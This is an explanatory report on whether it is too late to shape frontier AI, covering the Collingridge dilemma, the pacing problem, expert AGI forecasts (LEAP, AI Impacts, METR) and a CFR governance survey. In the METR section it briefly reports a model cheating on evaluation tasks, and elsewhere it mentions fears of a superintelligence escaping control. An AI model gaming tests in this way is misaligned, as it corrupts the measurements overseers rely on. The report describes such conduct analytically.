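# Expert Views on Whether It Is Too Late to Shape Frontier AI Development

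## What does "too late" mean when it is said of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. These systems run on foundation models, which are programs that developers train with large amounts of data and computing power and that people can use for many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named eight notable frontier models of March 2025, five from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and three from Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). Those models are now old, but the list still fairly reflects that a small number of companies in two countries build frontier AI.

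AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards and company rules that influence how people build and use AI. For example, a government might ban a kind of system, a legislature might require developers to publish their safety tests, or a company might withhold a model. Shaping frontier AI means using any of these means to change what developers would otherwise have done. Some experts think the chance to do this has passed or soon will. Others think there is still time, or that there is no deadline. They are often answering different questions, because "too late" is unclear unless someone says what it is too late for.

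### Five aims

The most ambitious aim is to stop development. Whether it is too late for that depends on the level of capability that AI would be stopped short of. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anyone who hoped to stop AI before it reached that level was therefore too late by the middle of 2025. The deadline is different for stopping short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, and different again for stopping short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work.

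Restraint is the common name for stopping, slowing or limiting the development of more capable AI systems. Slowing development delays the outcome without changing it, and can succeed where a stop would have been impossible. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s *American Heritage* interview with the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, describes how apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years, though England eventually got electricity. For AI, one tool would be a training threshold, a legal limit on the compute that a developer may use to train one model. Rivals who agreed to slow down together would also need verification, a way to check that each is keeping the agreement.

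Steering is about what developers build and how. Cars are a useful comparison. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recounts how industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. By then nobody could have prevented mass car use, but regulators could still change what cars emitted.

Another aim is to limit who has the technology. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. After that, no law could restrict R1 to selected users, but DeepSeek or the Chinese government could still decide to keep the company's next model private.

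Finally, people can try to limit the harm a system does once it exists. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make or use weapons of mass destruction. The model already had its capabilities by then, but the company could still restrict what users got out of it.

So one expert can say that it is too late to stop AI, and another that there is still time to limit the harm, without contradicting each other. But limiting harm is not always the aim that remains possible longest. People who fear that a superintelligent system would escape its makers' control expect the chance to limit harm to end on the day such a system starts operating. They think everything depends on what happens before then, which is one reason they put so much weight on restraint.

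### Impossible, costly and unlikely

A second ambiguity is in the word "can". A step may be impossible, or possible only with major sacrifices. It may also be possible, even without major sacrifices, but still unlikely because the people with the power to take it do not want to.

A government can have the power to regulate frontier AI even when it is unlikely to use it. In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. A forecaster who predicted the veto would have been right, but California could still have enacted the bill, since the legislature had passed it and it needed only the governor's signature. The likelihood of regulation can also change while the power to regulate remains the same. The Biden administration addressed foundation models in Executive Order 14110, and the next administration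 rescinded it, but the president could still issue such an order.

A claim of impossibility is much stronger and needs to be supported by an event that no later decision can reverse. The release of R1's parameters was such an event, but only for one aim and one model. A claim about cost needs an estimate of that cost and some idea of who would bear it.

A window is the period during which a given kind of influence over AI development is still possible without unacceptable losses. A point of no return is the moment after which nobody can recover that kind of influence. Which losses are acceptable is a value judgement, so two people can agree on exactly what losses a five-year halt would cause and still disagree about whether the window for it is open. One might expect advanced AI to do irreversible harm and accept a deep recession to avoid it, while the other expects cures for diseases and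 would not accept even a one-year delay. No further fact about AI policy would settle their disagreement, though facts about the risk might.

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, contains a classic statement of the worry that an easy step will become a hard one. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. These two conditions tend to hold at different times.

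The first half of the dilemma concerns knowledge. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in 1908, when its design and use would have been easy to change but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. The second half concerns control. By the time these effects were obvious, the car was hard to change because many other technologies depended on it and would have had to change too. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (Thierer, 2018) quotes Collingridge's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge went on to say that by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

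Control that is expensive and slow is still possible. Collingridge also wrote that control is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which gives some support to a gloomier reading. But the mechanism he describes, the growing dependence of one technology on another, is a reason to expect control to get harder over time. It doesn't imply a date after which control is impossible.

Collingridge did not conclude that people should give up, but that they should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with this remedy. Their example is a system of many small units, which leaves more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Croy doubts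 that the remedy works as Collingridge stated it. Making decisions easy to correct costs money, and a planner in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have known how much to spend on detecting it either. Croy also points out that knowledge comes by degrees, which I think is the better argument and the decisive one against any all-or-nothing reading.

Croy uses the electric car in 1990 as an example. Nobody could predict all the effects of adopting it, but they were much easier to forecast than those of the automobile had been in 1908.

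The historical record is better than the dilemma suggests. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the problem at its worst, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management, despite Chernobyl. The article attributes much of this success to concentration, with a small number of facilities, competent operators and layers of redundant protection. It adds that control can lag behind harm and catch up later only if natural systems do not collapse suddenly and the damage is reversible. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that few organisations can build it, but it also fits one of the article's categories of hard cases, technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

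AI also doesn't fit neatly into a scheme with one early stage and one late stage, because it is in both at once. Companies have already built today's models into their products and routines, so changing those models runs into the problem of control. Rules for superintelligence still face the problem of knowledge, since nobody has observed such a system at work. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions and is not a fixed fact of nature. If so, developers and governments have some influence over how quickly AI becomes harder to change.

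### The pacing problem and technological momentum

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise their rules, and courts wait for a case to reach them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the technology widely.

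Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a legislature can face either one without the other. In 1908, a legislature that could pass a law overnight would still not have known what to do about cars. Legislatures might also take ten years to act even when they can foresee a technology's effects perfectly.

The pacing problem implies that law lags behind technology, but law can still catch up, as it did with car exhausts. The lag becomes a deadline only where irreversible harm occurs before the law catches up. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. In such cases, regulators may have to step in before the damage has fully appeared, because a later, better-informed intervention may no longer work. Whether frontier AI is more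 like car exhausts or the trading tool depends on AI itself, not on how slowly law moves.

Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for what happens to large systems, such as electricity networks, as they grow. Andrew Feenberg explains in *Momentum* that once people have made and carried out the basic decisions, the system tends to continue in the same direction. Early choices shape the culture of the organisations that run it, and changing course becomes expensive. For example, Americans who took to the private car built remote suburbs and dismantled their public transport, so they could no longer return to the dense cities that buses and trolleys had served well.

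Hughes did not think this put technology beyond control. In the American Heritage interview, Hughes speaks of its "tremendous momentum" but also describes how the British protected their local governments by rejecting large regional power systems. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares London with Chicago. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated supply, while Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. British engineers were as good as their rivals. The difference came from Acts of Parliament, passed from 1882 onwards, that kept electricity supply within the old local boundaries. The result in London was high costs and low use. Britain had changed its own course, but the technology still advanced in Chicago and Germany.

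That system was young, but old ones can change too. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* describes an American electric utility system "massively transformed" within three decades. Momentum is therefore a reason to expect steering to get harder as money and habits accumulate, which is why *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) advises evaluating AI infrastructure before dependencies become difficult to reverse. But momentum gives no reason to expect a date after which steering is impossible. The analogy with electricity is also loose, because a power station stands for decades while developers replace their models within months, and each replacement is a chance to build something different. Momentum of the kind Hughes described is more likely to be found in the data centres and the companies around them.

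### A window claim from California

The month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for advice on governing generative AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. Because a governor commissioned it, the report is among the most official sources for claims about a window for action, though its contributors wrote in their own capacity and backed no particular bill.

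Bommasani and colleagues' main evidence on timing is the internet. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained when the internet went from a defence project to a commercial one, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the opportunity to secure the foundations had passed. Their account of the cost is less convincing, because they refer to "millions of dollars annually" and, in the next sentence, to consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which for the United States would be at least hundreds of billions.

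The case differs from Collingridge's account because researchers had pointed out the weaknesses long before the worm, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time and left the underlying structure alone. Secure foundations were possible but unlikely at first, and later became costly. The window closed for only one kind of steering. A court still convicted Morris under a 1986 law, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a lack of targeted legislation does not mean a lack of oversight.

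They draw on this history in a section headed "Policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", though they write only that the opportunity to establish effective AI governance "may not" stay open. They say they do not know whether those who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but that if they are, the consequences of inaction are extremely serious. They also grant that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its deployment. The window they have in mind is for evidence-based policy and clear rules for companies, with measures such as disclosure, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers, not for stopping superintelligence. They do not say when it will close or how a legislator would recognise that it had.

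## How fast do experts expect frontier AI to advance, and how have their forecasts fared?

Claims that it is too late to shape AI often rest on a belief about how soon far more capable systems will arrive. Two large projects have asked experts about this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned the same people repeatedly since 2025, and an older survey by the research group AI Impacts reached many more researchers. The typical LEAP expert expects AGI around the middle of the century. The same experts have so far tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming, which is some reason to doubt their later dates.

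### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on varied topics) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

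The Forecasting Research Institute sends its panelists a set of questions, which it calls a wave, roughly once a month. Panelists give numbers and explain their reasoning in writing, though not everyone answers each time. *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the answers of 277 experts.

Most questions get their final answer from something outside the panel, such as a test score or a published statistic. The exact wording matters a great deal. One question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

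Broader questions, such as whether AGI exists, have no outside measure to settle them, so the institute asks panelists to predict how the panel itself will answer later.

### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, measured against human performance in 2025. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority"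 of tasks is a looser requirement than one that covers every occupation, so it is somewhat unclear exactly what the forecast dates refer to.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a middle estimate of 2047.

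The year 2050 applies only to futures in which the panel comes to agree. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not falls between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, a 20 percent chance by 2039 is large enough to matter to a government that takes ten years to build an institution.

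Wave 8 also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In 2025 experts gave AI an average 63 percent chance of reaching at least level 8, and in 2026 they gave it about 70 percent. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Still, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level.

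Two later waves covered other subjects. Wave 9 was about risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026 and was about benefits such as longer lives and faster growth. The Wave 8 dates were therefore collected before the models and mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on compute trends fall in the 2030s. It adds that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

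### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The results appeared in a journal only in 2025, so they look more recent than they are. They matter now partly as a warning that the wording of a survey question can affect experts' forecasts.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

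The two predictions make little sense together. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks or earlier. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so their explanation holds only if many respondents ignored that instruction.

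A more likely explanation is that "task" brings to mind something short with a clear result, like the problems AI researchers test their systems on, while "occupation" brings to mind the whole job of a surgeon or teacher, including its awkward parts. Respondents asked about occupations had also just estimated when particular jobs would become automatable, which may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Because different people answered the two questions, no one had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

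Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Estimates of very small probabilities are even less stable. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

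It would therefore be misleading to quote either 2047 or 2116 as the date AI researchers expect. The change over time is more informative, because AI Impacts had used the same wordings the year before. Between the two surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. However respondents interpreted the questions, they expected these milestones sooner than the previous year's respondents had.

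### A forecast about task length

Short-term forecasts allow a better test because some have already come due. LEAP asked about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 80 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone.

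When Wave 8 opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, close to both median forecasts for the end of the year.

The experts' numbers, which go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, imply a doubling about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads the numbers from METR's data file, puts the actual doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, or just over four months. The experts also did not expect an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours until 2030, so their median answers implied a sharp slowdown, with only slightly more than one further doubling in three years or more. If the four-month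 trend had continued from Mythos Preview, models would have reached 8 hours around October 2026.

It is hard to say whether they did, because the measure has become less reliable. The interval around the Mythos figure runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and Metavert found no newer 80 percent figure in the data file on 6 October. One reason is that the tasks had become too easy, with only 5 of the 228 taking humans 16 hours or longer. Another is cheating, which METR (2026) found on some tasks when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

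In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50 percent horizon, METR's usual headline figure, the 80 percent horizon would be roughly 4 to 10 hours, since it is between a quarter and a tenth of the 50 percent horizon in Metavert's table. That would be above the median expert's forecast for the end of the year and possibly above the median forecast for 2030.

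The same update gives a reason not to bring the AGI date forward by the same proportion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and works best where a computer can check the answer. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which nobody can check the answer quickly. Experts who greatly underestimated progress in software may therefore have been less wrong about management or law.

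### Other forecasts that have come due

Several other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In LEAP's early waves, only 23 percent of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts in Wave 4 expected a score of 33 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

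People who follow AI professionally made similar mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The working week that Faisal reports is about 40 hours, which was close to Cotra's 80th percentile with a month of the year left.

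The pattern predates LEAP. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters have a good record on elections and wars, and they often do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but that assumption has not worked well for AI.

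Some forecasts were accurate or too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a forecasting exercise for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The last error matters for governance because politicians rarely act on issues voters don't think about.

Some forecasts are also hard to score, even in hindsight. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a prediction that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. By the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. But several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper, so the prediction counted as ambiguous.

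### What the Navier–Stokes proof says about a 60 percent forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median estimate was 60 percent. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more, and another quarter said 30 percent or less. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by AI agents, that settles one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month.

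This one outcome neither refutes nor vindicates the median expert, who thought the event more likely than not. Someone who says 60 percent should be right about six times in ten, which can only be checked over many such questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes such a test, which compared forecasts with outcomes on about a million questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

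The timing of AI's success is more informative than the success itself. If an expert thought AI had the same chance of succeeding in each year that it had not already done so, a 60 percent forecast for the whole period implies a chance of about 6 percent in the first year. An 81 percent forecast implies about 10 percent, and a 30 percent forecast implies a little over 2 percent. Most experts probably expected the chance to rise with time, which would make the first-year figures even lower.

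So the event was surprising given almost anyone's forecast, but less surprising given the optimists'. On these assumptions, it favours the expert who said 81 percent over the one who said 30 percent by between four and five to one. That should give the first expert's views more weight relative to the second's, but it is far from proof that the optimists are right about everything else.

The forecasts for FrontierMath, Navier–Stokes and task horizons missed for the same reason, which is that AI got better at problems with checkable answers faster than most experts expected. The misses therefore can't simply be added up as separate failures. They are strong evidence about progress on such problems, but weaker evidence about the rest of what AGI would have to do.

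### Votes reported as probabilities

The institute initially misdescribed one well-known LEAP result. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in November 2025 that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23 percent of the panel will call progress rapid would answer 23 percent. So would an expert who sees a 23 percent chance of progress so obviously rapid that the whole panel agrees, even though the first expert thinks that outcome is impossible.

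A predicted vote share equals the probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and nobody would choose it in any other. Suppose instead that 80 percent would choose it in a rapid world and 10 percent in any other. An average answer of 23 percent would then correspond to a probability of about 19 percent. The difference is modest in this example, but nobody knows what the real percentages would be.

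A member of the institute's team defended the method, which has a history in forecasting research and lets researchers reward accurate answers to questions that have no objective test. But by early December the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in Wave 8 does not have this fault, because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. The answers are still forecasts of other people's opinions, and panelists could argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

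Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot, including AI that could do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person about eight hours. This objection has held up less well, at least for software, given METR's later measurements.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly argues that a February 2026 LEAP article on when AI will forecast better than people lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the advice to read the full reports is sound.

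The institute selected the experts, who agreed to make regular forecasts, so they may differ from colleagues who find such exercises pointless. More than a third work on AI policy, some of them at groups founded because their founders expected AI to matter a great deal. The data give little sign that this moves the forecast dates earlier. When the institute compared the professions with one another on each suitable question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. The large differences are within each profession. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

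### Why a short timeline is not enough

Even if the median expert is badly wrong and AGI arrives in 2029, it would be too late for a given measure only if putting it in place takes longer than the time left before its point of no return. An AGI forecast doesn't provide either duration.

The point of no return depends on the policy and need not be the day AGI arrives. It is already too late to restrict DeepSeek's R1, but it may never be too late to require companies to report accidents. A long timeline is therefore not reassuring by itself. Someone can accept LEAP's dates and still believe that it will be too late for some kinds of restraint by 2028.

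The time a measure takes varies even more. A treaty can take ten years to negotiate, which is too long if the timeline is three years. An export-control order would still be possible on that timeline, because it can take effect the day a government issues it.

It would also be circular to use LEAP's forecasts to argue that governance makes no difference, because they already contain guesses about governance. LEAP asked panelists what they expect to happen, all things considered, so an expert who expects strict regulation will give a later date than one who expects none. To test whether governance matters, one would need to know how much the date would move if, say, the United States and China agreed on a training threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind, and note that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the forecasts do not show how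 a decision would change the outcome.

Sarma and colleagues take seriously the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, they write, governments would have to do much of their preparation in far less time, and events might overtake it entirely. They conclude that this is an argument for urgency, not against preparing. That is right for measures a government can hurry, such as an order or an emergency statute. But a short timeline is a real objection to measures nobody can hurry, and supporters of those measures need either a faster version or a reason to think the timeline is wrong.

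## Do surveyed experts expect governance to keep pace?

The years left before AGI matter less if governments won't use them. Most respondents to a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts and a 2024 survey of European AI specialists expected rules to lag behind AI. American national security professionals were also pessimistic about their own institutions. LEAP's experts were more hopeful on a narrower question, with the typical expert thinking it as likely as not that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of a model by 2030. These answers are all forecasts of what governments will do, and very few survey questions come close to covering what governments could still do.

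### International rules in 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed its members and a network of partner institutes abroad between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, opened with two main questions, which respondents answered on a slider from 0 to 100. In one, they predicted how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035. The scale had all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms at one end, and each running its own competing framework at the other.

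The median answer was 29, where 100 means fully coherent. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent of respondents chose a score below 50 and 52 percent chose one below 30.

This forecast is about whether countries will agree on rules, not how strict those rules will be. If the United States, China and the EU each adopted strict but incompatible licensing rules, the right answer would be close to "fully fragmented", even though every major developer would face regulation. The forecast is more discouraging for restraints that require rivals to accept a common limit, such as a shared training threshold.

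On the other slider, the experts predicted how many actors would be able to build frontier systems, from two or three at one end to dozens at the other. Forty-six percent expected capability to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60. Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps may disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring ever more data and computing power, which would keep most developers out. The number of developers matters for governance because a few large ones are easier to supervise than dozens of scattered ones.

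The narrow majority for spreading exists only because of the oldest respondents. According to Brandt and Segal, 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, as did 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. Without the oldest group, a majority of about 57 percent would have expected concentration.

Of the roughly 230 respondents who gave personal details, 41 percent were 65 or older and 84 percent were based in North America. Only 3 percent were based in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides very little evidence about how experts in China see the prospects for common rules, which would not mean much without China. On a five-point scale, 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI at four or five, while 73 percent rated their knowledge of international relations that highly. These respondents are therefore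 better judges of whether governments will agree than of how fast AI will advance.

### Domestic institutions and the missing treaty result

CFR also asked how well domestic institutions in different countries, such as regulators and courts, would have kept pace with AI by 2035. Only 5 percent of respondents thought they would keep pace. The other 95 percent did not necessarily all expect institutions to lag, because the scale had a neutral option, "neither lagging nor keeping pace", and CFR has not published how many chose each answer. The question also treated all countries together, so respondents could not say that they expected, for example, European regulators to manage well and most others to manage badly.

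CFR also asked a more precise question about whether a multilateral treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035. To count, the treaty would have to bind its members and include verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards for nuclear material. Of CFR's questions, this one bears most directly on whether countries could restrain AI development together, but CFR doesn't give the answers on its results page or in its summary article.

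Brandt and Segal report that respondents most often expected such a framework, if one emerged, to come from an agreement between the United States and China. This doesn't show how likely respondents thought a framework was, since a person who thought a treaty almost impossible could have given the same answer.

### Would a serious accident change the forecast?

CFR listed seven events and asked how much each would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within the next three years. More than 70 percent said a serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions would make governance more coherent, and only 9 percent expected it to have minimal effect. Opinion was more divided on mass protests against AI, which 44 percent thought would bring countries' rules closer together and 35 percent thought would make little difference. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict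 between the United States and China would push them further apart.

A binding treaty also scored above 70 percent, but that result is nearly true by definition, because a binding treaty is a set of common rules. The accident result is more informative because it suggests that most of these experts think governments can coordinate but lack a strong enough reason to.

Brandt and Segal's summary article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, draws conclusions that the survey answers don't support. They write that more than 70 percent of respondents called a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change", and infer that things will get worse before they get better. But CFR had asked respondents to suppose that an accident had happened. It did not ask how likely one was, or whether it was more likely than the other six events to come first. The article also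 has a heading stating that experts agree governance "is failing", though the slider questions were about 2035.

In Wave 9 of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when such an event would happen if it happened at all, and the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031 and an even chance that it would be by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. On these forecasts, anyone counting on a disaster of this size to bring countries together will probably have to wait beyond the period CFR asked about. A smaller incident could still have international repercussions, and CFR did not define "serious".

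### When might a government restrict a release?

In the same wave, LEAP's experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50 percent chance by 2030.

The typical panelist thought a restriction by 2030 was about three times as likely as a major AI-driven disaster by 2031. This rough comparison suggests that many panelists expect a government to step in before a disaster forces it to.

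Those who gave early dates cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. They also noted that the EU would gain new powers under Article 93 of its AI Act in August 2026. Those who gave late dates argued that governments have less need to intervene when companies hold models back themselves. They added that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology, and seldom stop a company from publishing it.

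Both sides of this argument cite Anthropic's restraint. Which reading is better depends on whether other developers would show the same restraint with an equally capable model. If one would not, the case for leaving the matter to companies fails just when it is most needed.

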